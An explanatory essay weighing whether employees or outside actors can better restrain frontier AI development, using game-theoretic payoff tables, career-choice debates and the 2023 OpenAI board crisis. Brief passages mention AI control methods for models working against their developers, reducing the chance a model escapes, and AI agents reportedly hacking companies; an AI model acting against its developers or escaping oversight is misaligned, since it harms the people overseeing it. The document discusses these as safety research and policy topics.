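# Whether people inside or outside AI companies can better restrain frontier development

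## The question and the means of restraint on each side

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The heads of several of these companies have warned that the technology could lead to catastrophe, but have continued to build stronger models. People who share this worry disagree about who could restrain development. Some look to people inside the companies, who decide what to build and when, while others look to legislators, courts, independent testers, campaigners and voters. The disagreement matters in practice to anyone deciding whether to join or leave such a company.

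Company leaders often call for outside control themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the television interviewer Anderson Cooper in November 2025 that a small group of AI leaders, including himself, should not be in charge of the technology's future, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", as quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But an executive can call for outside rules and keep racing until they arrive, so these statements don't settle which side can better restrain development.

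### Insiders, outsiders and four degrees of restraint

An insider has a formal role at a frontier developer, as an executive, board member or employee. An outsider tries to influence the company without having such a role. People can move between the two groups. A researcher who resigns, for example, becomes an outsider with a good deal of inside knowledge.

Restraint means any act that makes frontier development slower, conditional on safety, or stopped. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, treats "capability restraint" as one of three things that safe development depends on, beside progress in safety research and the ability to evaluate risk. So broad a word needs a scale. Four degrees will serve for the cases that follow:

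1. Words. The company changes what it says. In May 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement, which Time reported, calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.
2. Procedures. The company changes the rules it works by, such as the tests a model must pass before release. The change can run in either direction. Anthropic's rewritten safety policy leaves the company much less bound by its own rules than before, according to Fortune (2026).
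3. Releases. The company delays, narrows or withholds a model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had not released when it disclosed in April 2026 that the model could find and exploit long-hidden flaws in widely used software.
4. Training. The company changes which models it trains, or when. Altman said that a security incident in July 2026 forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reported.

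Only the fourth degree acts directly on the growth of capability. A company can still use an unreleased model to help build its successor, and Quartz (2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase. Words are the easiest degree, and research on other industries gives some reason to discount them. The Erb Institute's *Insider social change agents can spur action on urgent societal issues* summarises a review of 409 articles, which describes most corporate efforts at social change as "symbolic and peripheral", with loose ties to the core business. Still, staff and critics can later hold a company to a public promise.

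### What each side can do

Insiders have five means of restraint: formal authority, argument, technical work, disclosure and resignation. Formal authority is the strongest, but few people hold it. A board can dismiss a chief executive, and a chief executive can cut a budget or stop a launch. Everyone else has to persuade colleagues and managers. Researchers can also build tests that reveal dangers and safeguards that make a cautious release possible, and they can decline to build other things. Insiders can disclose what they know to a regulator or the public. The Hill reported that in 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that staff were "among the few people" able to hold the companies accountable, but that confidentiality agreements blocked them from speaking. Resignation is the last resort because those who resign give up the other four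 means. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Outsiders also have five means of restraint. Legislators can bind every company in their jurisdiction at once, which no insider can do. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from the lead sponsors of three state laws, calls recent reports of AI agents hacking companies a warning shot. An attorney general or a private party can sue to block a transaction or win damages. Auditors can examine models and procedures, though usually only to the extent that the company or the law allows. Publicity can lead customers, recruits, investors and voters to put pressure on a company. Finally, outsiders can control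 inputs. Data centers need land and electricity, so a county can delay a developer by refusing a permit, even if it knows nothing about the developer's models, though the developer may well build elsewhere.

### Voice, exit and dependence on the employer

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways members can respond to an organization's decline. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change the organization through complaint, proposal or protest, which he called voice. A credible threat to leave gives weight to a complaint, but easy exit can also reduce complaints, because the people who care most about the decline tend to leave first. Hirschman argued that loyalty keeps some of them in the organization long enough to speak up.

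In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) applied the idea to AI researchers and attributed their influence to their scarcity. Belfield takes bargaining power to be the ability to impose losses on the other side for failing to agree while bearing one's own. Companies were then paying specialists with little or no industry experience $300,000 to $500,000 a year, so losing them hurt the companies. Belfield's main example is Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract at Google. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April 2018, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Two months later, news broke of a secret Google project to build a censored search engine for China. The Maven campaign had given employees no say over later projects, and two employees wrote that fighting one dubious project after another amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

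Skilled staff at AI companies may not remain scarce. If models write most of a company's code, its engineers will probably have less leverage when they threaten to walk out, though the few researchers who direct the models could become harder to replace.

Research on activism in and around companies usually separates insiders from outsiders by how much they know about the organization and how much they depend on it. *Why Do Some Social Movements Succeed While Others Fail?*, a student essay published by E-International Relations, summarises a scheme from a 2016 review by the management scholars Forrest Briscoe and Abhinav Gupta, in which insiders score high on both measures and outsiders score low on both.

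Briscoe and Gupta's article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes two cases in which employees used their knowledge of whom to ask, which an outsider would have lacked. A manager at Bloomberg who wanted the company to develop environmental and governance metrics met scepticism, then won wider support by getting the endorsement of a respected manager in the traditional equities group. At Nike in 2018, a group of managers informally surveyed coworkers about sexism and racism, and the results led executives to open a formal investigation and replace senior people.

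Employees who try to restrain their company also depend on it for their livelihood. After 20,000 Google workers walked out in 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment, 45 employees documented retaliation, including demotion, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Briscoe and Gupta add that employees with skills the employer can't easily replace run less risk. Staff at frontier developers often hold equity as well, so they can lose money if the company slows down. Some who speak out withhold their names. Of the 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 employee statement on slowing development, 267 were anonymous when akrolsmir (2026) copied the list.

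Independence lets outsiders be blunter. Briscoe and Gupta (2016) conclude that disruption gets attention, while evidence and persuasion change minds. Either group can use either approach. Lisa Buchter and Élise Lobbedez studied campaigns for LGBT rights in French workplaces, and NEOMA's *Insiders and outsiders* (2026) reports that employees sometimes threatened their company's reputation while outside groups offered it advice. The two sides also exchanged evidence. Employees could show the gap between promises and practice, and outside groups could use this evidence to rank companies publicly. Kellogg Insight describes research by Brayden King and colleagues in which the moral outrage that mobilises outside activists did not work the same way on employees.

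Most of this evidence comes from campaigns over benefits, harassment, emissions and single contracts. A company can concede on any of those and keep its main business. Slowing the training of frontier models would directly affect that business, so the record of employee activism probably overstates what staff can achieve there.

### Why one company hesitates to slow down alone

Even if staff fully persuade an executive, the company still has rivals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competition could create a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A small example with invented numbers shows when that happens.

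Two equal companies, A and B, each choose between slowing down and racing. Each earns 6 if both slow and 7 if both race, because racing brings better products sooner. If only one races, it takes most of the market and earns 10, leaving its rival 2. Racing also risks a disaster that would harm both companies. Let D be each company's expected loss from that risk, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by what the company would lose in it. One company racing creates the full risk, because the danger comes from the most capable model, whoever built it. The table gives A's payoffs; B's are the mirror image.

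| Choices | D = 0 | D = 2 | D = 5 | D = 2, with a penalty of 6 for racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A races, B slows | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| A slows, B races | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Both race | 7 | 5 | 2 | −1 |

With no danger, racing pays better whatever the rival does, and both companies prefer a shared race to a shared slowdown. Game theorists call this a deadlock. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once D passes 1. At D = 2, each company still does better by racing, since 8 beats 6 against a slow rival and 5 beats 0 against a fast one, but both would get 6 by slowing together and only 5 by racing together. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race game with a similar threshold. Before accounting for risk, two players who are always unsafe expect a total of 68 each, against 59 each for two who are always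 safe, so the dilemma appears only when the risk of losing everything exceeds about 13%.

When D is above 4, a company is no longer tempted to race if it is sure its rival will slow. At D = 5, for example, it would get 6 by slowing too and 5 by racing. If it expects the rival to race, it still races, because racing gets it 2 and slowing gets it −3. This is a stag hunt, which *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) describes as a game that sets trust against a sure gain. Slowing is the better choice only if the chance that the rival also slows exceeds 5/(D + 1), which is 83% when D is 5 and still 50% when D is 9.

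Insiders and outsiders can change different parts of this table. Insiders who measure a danger, or persuade an executive that it is real, raise the value of D that the company acts on. They can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but they can't assure the company that a rival will slow too. Anthropic's idea of a "race to the top" amounts to a hope that good conduct at one company will change the choices of the others. D also counts only the company's own losses, so it could stay small even if a disaster did enormous harm to the public. A court that awarded damages would make the company bear some of that harm, which would raise D.

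An outside rule lowers the payoff to racing by penalizing it. At D = 2, an expected penalty between 2 and 5 creates a stag hunt, in which slowing is the better choice only if the rival also slows. An expected penalty above 5 makes slowing better whatever the rival does. Detection matters as much as severity, since a fine of 12 with an even chance of discovery is an expected penalty of only 6.

Real companies choose repeatedly and can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously set their development speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace *g*, a fraction of top development speed. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β. If the hazard of racing is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race. Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and joint pacing (keeping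 capability from outrunning safety) are stable. Above (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 0.9, in the middle range between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. A leader who slows while its rival always races ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced at once, a small loss but enough to make racing the better choice. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone notices. An embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with ongoing access to a company's models and staff, would be an outside remedy that shortens the delay in detecting cheating without needing a penalty.

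Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead, according to Fortune. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that one lab's restraint can help, though much less than a common rule. Gan models three racing labs that each use half their computing power for capability research, and assumes that this race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce their share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls by 18 percentage points to 57%. If a common rule imposes the same cut on all three, the risk falls to 6%. One lab acting alone gets 27% of that benefit. These risk levels depend on the model's assumptions, and if the prize for leading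 is smaller, rivals can respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

A joint promise without enforcement does badly in Gan's model. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it removes at least 8.3 points of cumulative hazard, while an industry under a common rule would accept a month that removes 0.25 points. Most of the difference comes from competition for market leadership, so if all the labs kept to the agreed slow pace, each would gain by breaking the agreement.

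The content of a rule matters too. In Gan's model, when each lab must spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but faces no limit on speed, the labs put all the rest into capability research and the risk falls only to 54%. Adding a common limit on speed lowers it to 4%. A rule also changes the payoffs only between the companies it binds, so a company under the rule still faces the original payoffs against a rival outside it. Axios reported that American labs and policymakers fear a slowdown by the United States alone would give China the lead.

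## Arguments for and against taking a job at a frontier AI company

Models of an AI race represent each company as a single decision-maker. A worried engineer with a job offer decides only whether to take one job at a company that will keep operating either way. People who agree about the danger of frontier AI give such engineers opposite advice on whether to accept.

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, says the answer depends on the role, the company and the person. Unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leadership, it advises against most jobs, including sales and fundraising, because they mainly help the company grow and bring more powerful systems sooner. It counts some jobs in safety research, governance and security among the best available for reducing risk. The article describes the industry as of summer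 2024, so its judgments of particular companies are old, but people still frame the debate around its distinction between roles.

The two kinds of job can overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control and helped make chatbots a commercial success.

### The case for going inside

Some safety research needs the newest models, a lot of computing power and colleagues who know how the company trains its systems. Insiders may also have access to models that outsiders never see. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more and more of the models with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.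 If they are right, outsiders will increasingly be studying older models.

Insiders also have a shorter path from research to practice. A safety method reduces risk only if a company uses it. An outside researcher has to publish the method, hope that someone who works on the model reads it, and persuade that person to change what they do. Inside a company, that persuasion is a manager's job. The difference matters more if little time remains. Still, companies do adopt outside work. The nonprofit Redwood Research developed AI control, a set of methods for limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developers, and the companies took it up later.

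Influence over decisions is a weaker reason to join. 80,000 Hours says the chance to shape a company's culture is a bonus that probably shouldn't be a big part of anyone's motive. Its 2026 page *What should you do next?* is more urgent with people who already have such jobs, telling them that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". The page gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. The other two are people who left. Jade Leung is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project. Their careers suggest that a few years inside a company can be useful preparation for working outside, which is a different argument for joining than influence over the company's decisions.

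Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, makes a detailed case for joining a frontier AI company, though he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave.

Carlsmith considers the objection that people who want restraint should work outside the companies, because the companies have strong incentives to resist it. He replies first that somebody has to use the time gained through restraint to learn how to make AI systems safe. He also argues that companies are well placed to promote restraint by, for example, setting a good example in testing for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation. But in a footnote he says he is wary of any plan that relies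 on Anthropic doing such things at significant cost to its business. This greatly weakens the second reply, since a real slowdown would be costly.

One commenter objected that Carlsmith had overlooked the option of opposing the companies, such as by lobbying for an international treaty. Carlsmith does say he might do more good elsewhere, but he chose not to explain that part of his reasoning, which is the most important part for many applicants.

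### Ten concerned people in a careless company

Carlsmith chose the company whose attitude to safety he liked best. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research asks what worried staff could do at a much worse one. Shlegeris imagines a developer that is in a great hurry, bad at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. Ten of its employees are seriously concerned about misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The company sometimes mentions AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously.

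The ten employees can't give orders, but they have some freedom because the company, like many startups, lets people who take on a task decide how to do it. They keep that freedom as long as leaving them alone is less trouble than firing them. Any safety measure they introduce therefore has to fit a small budget, which Shlegeris sometimes pictures as 3% of the company's computing power. It must also require almost no effort from their colleagues, who will undo a measure that makes their own work harder. A measure can be complicated if only the team has to deal with the complications.

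Within those limits, Shlegeris thinks the ten could substantially reduce the risk. They could collect concrete evidence of danger to win more support, make it less likely that a model escapes or does other serious harm, and work toward a model they could trust with more of the research. They would also need help from outside the company, where far more of the worried people will be. Outsiders can develop methods now that a team with little money could adopt later. If the careless company leads the field, a more careful rival might do more good by producing safety research for the leader to use than by making its own models safer.

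One commenter, Zac, replied that Shlegeris "far overestimates" the influence and resources such staff would have. Another, Rohin, argued that almost no useful measure leaves everyone else's work untouched, because large companies run complicated systems under many constraints. Rohin then allowed an exception for after-the-fact checks on the company's own use of its models. A third commenter thought Rohin was generalising too much from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most.

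They also disagreed about how much computing power the team would get. Ten people out of about 1,000 researchers would get 1% if the company divided it by headcount. A defender of the 3% figure said the team could get more than its share because some of its projects would be easy to justify on other grounds. Rohin estimated perhaps 0.3%, because safety teams need less computing power than teams that build new models, and a careless company would value their work less. Rohin thought even 0.3% would be enough for useful work. The colleagues' patience would probably limit the team more than computing power would.

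Rohin also doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would accomplish much, and someone conceded in reply that some of them would need unusual political skill. Another commenter worried that the company might stop its teams from sharing information, avoid hiring such people, or use AI so that a small trusted group could run its main project. The last possibility has become easier to imagine since January 2025, because models now write most of the code at a company like Anthropic.

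Shlegeris usually advises people against quitting a company that has very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, because many people there would already try to put reasonable measures in place, so one more adds less. By this reasoning, applicants worried about AI risk should give the most consideration to the companies that people with the same worries like least. In practice, they seem to prefer companies where more people share their concerns. Carlsmith felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have joining some of its competitors, and he accepts that his move adds to a concentration of safety researchers there that has real costs.

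### Little power and few chances to warn

Opponents of joining think an employee cannot restrain a frontier company even modestly. In their view, such a company mainly produces research that brings dangerous systems closer, and no newcomer can slow it down. To try, a newcomer would have to gain influence, keep independent views while rising through the company, push it to act against its financial interest, and then withstand the backlash. Each objection uses up goodwill the employee needs for the next. Even success at one company might change little, because the most reckless company sets the pace.

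Defenders of taking these jobs reply that a company's choices depend on what its people believe, and that the stakes are high enough that even a tiny improvement would justify a career. They argue that if the companies have a 20% chance of building safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), raising it to 20.01% would be a remarkable achievement for one person.

Critics respond that the recruit may also do damage. Suppose that independent researchers, given enough time, have an 80% chance of solving the problem, that this doesn't depend on the companies' 20% chance, and that one success is enough. Raising the companies' chance by 0.01 percentage points then adds only 0.002 points to the overall chance, because four times out of five the independent researchers would have succeeded anyway. If the recruit also speeds up the company, leaving the independent researchers less time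 and lowering their chance by 0.0025 points, the gain disappears. Nobody can measure effects this small, but the example shows that the answer depends heavily on who is more likely to solve the problem, and people who disagree about working at a company often already disagree about that.

A second reason to want worried people inside is that they could sound an alarm. Opponents reply that companies fear leaks and are likely to show their most sensitive results only to senior staff, so a recent hire may never see what the public needs to know. Someone who does speak up may lose access, even if the law prevents a dismissal, so they have to choose the moment carefully and may wait too long. Ambiguous evidence may also alarm an expert without persuading a legislator.

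An insider whom the company can't identify may keep both the job and the access, and could warn again, so the claim that insiders get only one chance looks too strong. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders who raise concerns, has documented 6 cases in which they did so under their own names and 16 in which they did so anonymously. It found that over the past year anonymous reports through journalists had far outnumbered public ones. But readers have less reason to trust an anonymous warning, and a count of cases doesn't show what the warnings achieved.

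### Money, belonging and respectability

An employee with the power to restrain a company might lose the wish to use it. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, tells people who joined a frontier company in order to influence it that they are deluded and should quit (*Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, 2025). In 2016 she favoured placing safety-minded people at OpenAI, which was still small enough for them to affect its culture. She believes that this chance had gone by the time ChatGPT appeared, when the product became extremely valuable and the race began in earnest. A recruit now joins perhaps a thousand colleagues at a company with duties to its investors, and in her words the influence "goes entirely the other way". Pay, prestige and the hope of fixing things from within make it hard for recruits to notice the change in themselves and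 hard to leave.

Elmore thinks the greatest harm occurs outside the companies, where people keep quiet about the danger because they have signed confidentiality agreements, hope to get a job at a company, or trust friends who already work at one. She would give up whatever safety staff achieve inside the companies if they would speak freely and press for regulation instead.

One commenter disagreed, saying they had not seen such work inevitably corrupt people. They thought people seeking jobs in AI policy felt more pressure to watch their words than people who dealt with the companies. A job at a company can also give a speaker more expertise and credibility. For example, the commenter argued, a Google DeepMind paper on safety and security would have had much less effect on public discussion if an unaffiliated group had written it. Elmore replied that the most important thing is whether the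 public comes to see building ever larger models as wrong, and that technical papers won't bring that about in time. They disagreed about how restraint would come about, so better evidence on whether employees change their minds would not have settled the argument.

Another commenter did not accept the conclusion but agreed that people may well underestimate how much money and status shape their beliefs, and overestimate how much they influence others. The commenter suggested that those who join anyway should live well below their salary, keep most of their friends outside the company and announce in advance what would make them leave. Carlsmith has taken similar precautions. He published his main views on AI before joining Anthropic, and agreed with the company that he could write freely about AI in a personal capacity, needing approval only for writing about his work there. He still expects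 some risk of bias from his salary, shares and colleagues. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. His departure shows that money doesn't keep everyone at a company, but people who stay because of it would be much harder to identify.

Critics also argue that safety staff make their employer look respectable. A company can point to its safety research when it asks customers, recruits or legislators for trust, even if that research has no effect on which models it trains. Carlsmith concedes that his move may signal more approval of Anthropic than he feels. He published his disagreements partly to correct that impression, but many more people will learn that he joined than will read them. Some defenders answer that companies have much less expensive ways to win goodwill than studying human extinction, which much of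 the public finds strange. That may be true of the public, but it is less convincing for the small group of skilled researchers who worry about extinction and whom the companies would like to hire.

### Who would take the job otherwise

People who accept these jobs often say that someone less careful would otherwise have taken them. Testing this claim requires comparing what the person who accepted and the person who would have replaced them would each do with the job and without it.

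Suppose a hypothetical engineer, Alex, has an offer to do safety work at a frontier AI company, and that points measure reductions in the risk of catastrophe. In that job, Alex would do 10 points of good through safety work and 4 points of harm by helping the company move faster, for a net 6. Alex would achieve 5 points by working for an independent evaluator instead. The next candidate for the company job might be a less worried engineer, who would do 3 points of good and 4 of harm, for a net −1, or an equally worried but slightly less able one, who would do 9 of good and 4 of harm, for a net 5. The table shows the combined totals for Alex and the next candidate.

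| Next candidate for the job | Alex accepts | Alex declines | Effect of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less worried; would otherwise work outside AI | 6 + 0 = 6 | 5 − 1 = 4 | +2 |
| Equally worried; would otherwise work outside AI | 6 + 0 = 6 | 5 + 5 = 10 | −4 |
| Equally worried; would otherwise do independent safety work worth 4 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 0 |
| Nobody; the company leaves the job unfilled | 6 | 5 | +1 |

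Alex's own work is the same in every row, yet accepting helps in two cases and does harm in one. Alex's alternative matters just as much. If the independent work were worth 8 points instead of 5, every figure in the last column would fall by 3, and declining would be better in all four cases. Somebody else might also have taken Alex's independent job. If grants are scarce and Alex's grant takes money from another good researcher, Alex's real contribution outside could be nearer 1 point than 5, which would make accepting look much better.

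Safety teams at well-regarded companies attract many more worried applicants than they can hire, so the second and third rows probably describe those jobs best. The first row fits the careless company that Shlegeris imagines, where the next candidate may have no interest in safety. When asked what would happen if all the safety-minded staff left, Elmore said that almost nothing would change at the companies. In effect, she gives Alex and the less worried engineer the same score for the job, so the choice depends only on the value of the outside work.

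The replacement argument is much weaker for a job that mainly speeds up development. If Alex would do 10 points of harm in such a job and the next candidate 9, accepting adds a point of harm, even before counting what Alex could have done elsewhere. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that a company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, which means more harm if the work is harmful. It adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent, in which case a new recruit increases the total amount of work done rather than simply taking someone else's place.

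### What surveys of staff can settle

Some of the premises in this debate are moral, so surveys cannot settle them. Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but also that a person may work for a harmful institution if their own work there does good. 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work even if someone else would otherwise do it. There is limited evidence on the empirical questions of how worried the next candidate would be, how much influence staff have, and whether employment changes their views.

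A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts is a rough guide to the next candidate's views. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about humanity losing control of AI (Fortune, 2026). The next candidate may therefore have some concern about the danger. But the survey covered the field as a whole, before ChatGPT, and a researcher who gives a 5% chance of extinction may do nothing about it at work.

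Many of the companies' own staff are worried. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report for the US government that found significant concern among workers at leading companies. The staff statement of July 2026 gathered more than 1,300 signatures, according to Fortune. People chose whether to sign it, though, so the total doesn't measure what share of staff agree, let alone what they can achieve.

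Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, seven of whom worked at frontier companies and four of whom had done so before. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI capabilities than company researchers were. This counts somewhat against the idea that company jobs lull people into thinking little will happen, but it doesn't refute Elmore, since someone can expect explosive growth and still want to be the one who builds it. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject.

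AIWI has opened an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover which concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how companies assess a concern and which channels exist for reporting it. AIWI plans to publish the answers in a report, and they should help test the argument that insiders can sound an alarm. They will be less useful for showing whether employment changes people's views. For that, researchers would have to question the same people before they joined and again some years later, including any who had left.

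Surveys could also help with the recurring problem that one employee has little leverage alone. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, would begin by surveying researchers about a pledge to walk out together if a set trigger was reached. A company that can easily replace one engineer would struggle to replace a large part of its research staff at once, so the replacement argument would lose most of its force. The proposal's first list of companies includes Alibaba and DeepSeek in China as well as the leading Western developers. It leaves open whether Western researchers would still take part if the pledge excluded the Chinese companies, and to what extent Chinese researchers could join.

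## OpenAI's board removes its chief executive, 2023

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By Monday night 97% of the employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless he came back, and by late Tuesday he had his job again. The employees were not trying to slow development, and the directors may not have been either, so the episode does not clearly show whether formal power lets insiders restrain a developer. People often cite it as proof that such power achieves little, because few insiders have ever had as much of it at a frontier developer as those directors did.

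### A board designed to put the mission before the money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit that could take investors' money and pay staff in shares, with a cap on what either group could earn. The first investors could make up to 100 times what they put in. Two of the founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, co-wrote the announcement, OpenAI (2019), which said that the nonprofit's board would control the company and that every investor and employee would sign an agreement putting the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, ahead of their own financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

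Four years later, OpenAI still described its business arm as "fully controlled" by the nonprofit, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Brockman, and chief scientist Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. These three could dismiss the chief executive and had a duty to the mission. They held no shares in OpenAI, so they had no financial stake in its growth.

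They also needed the votes. In *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, sworn testimony from October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and got one when several directors left in quick succession for unrelated reasons. The 2019 company structure had given the board its authority, but whether anyone could use it depended on which directors had recently left.

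### Five days in November

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed the dismissal and told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon the next day. Their public statement, OpenAI (2023), gave as its only reason that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's work. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours.

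Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Its executives learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from a later lawsuit. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion. On Sunday night its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

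The directors meanwhile replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter.

The staff who signed the letter wanted Altman and Brockman back, every director to resign, and two new lead independent directors. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees had signed by the end of Monday. Sutskever signed three days after he had helped to dismiss Altman. When lawyers later asked why he changed sides, he said he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed".

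In the settlement on Tuesday, November 21, Altman returned as chief executive under a board of three: D'Angelo, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and technology executive Bret Taylor, who would oversee an investigation of the dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

Microsoft had no vote, but it had considerable influence over who joined the new board. During the talks, Altman sent names to Nadella and his colleagues, who approved or objected. Nadella testified in 2026 that he had opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI (GeekWire covered the hearing). He added that Altman's side had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Still, his objections were commercial, and they helped decide who would oversee a nonprofit's mission.

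### What the directors said under oath

Most of what the public knows about the directors' reasons comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. He lost the case in 2026. The witnesses testified under oath, but Musk's lawyers chose many of the published exhibits to support his case.

Sutskever had written the directors a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions go away. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever admitted he had not checked several of her accounts with the people involved, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

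McCauley agreed in her deposition that six incidents had contributed to the decision, as Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, reported from the unsealed files:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told the directors that the safety board, which reviewed releases, had approved three enhancements to the model GPT-4, when it had not approved them all.
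- He did not tell them about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the safety board's review.
- He did not tell them before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- He misreported the legal department as having said that another model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed no safety review.
- He claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.

Four of the six have to do with safety, but five are complaints that Altman misreported something or failed to disclose it. The directors did not conclude that GPT-4 Turbo was too dangerous to release, and Sutskever could not say whether the model had gone through the safety review after all.

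Toner gave much the same account at the trial. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that she attributed the decision to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, rather than to any single act. She had learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and by then was used to the board not knowing much. She also said that Altman had helped to deadlock the search for a director with safety expertise by proposing people from commercial startups. The safety candidates included the well-known AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley told the court that she and her colleagues had "real doubts" about trusting what Altman told them, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise.

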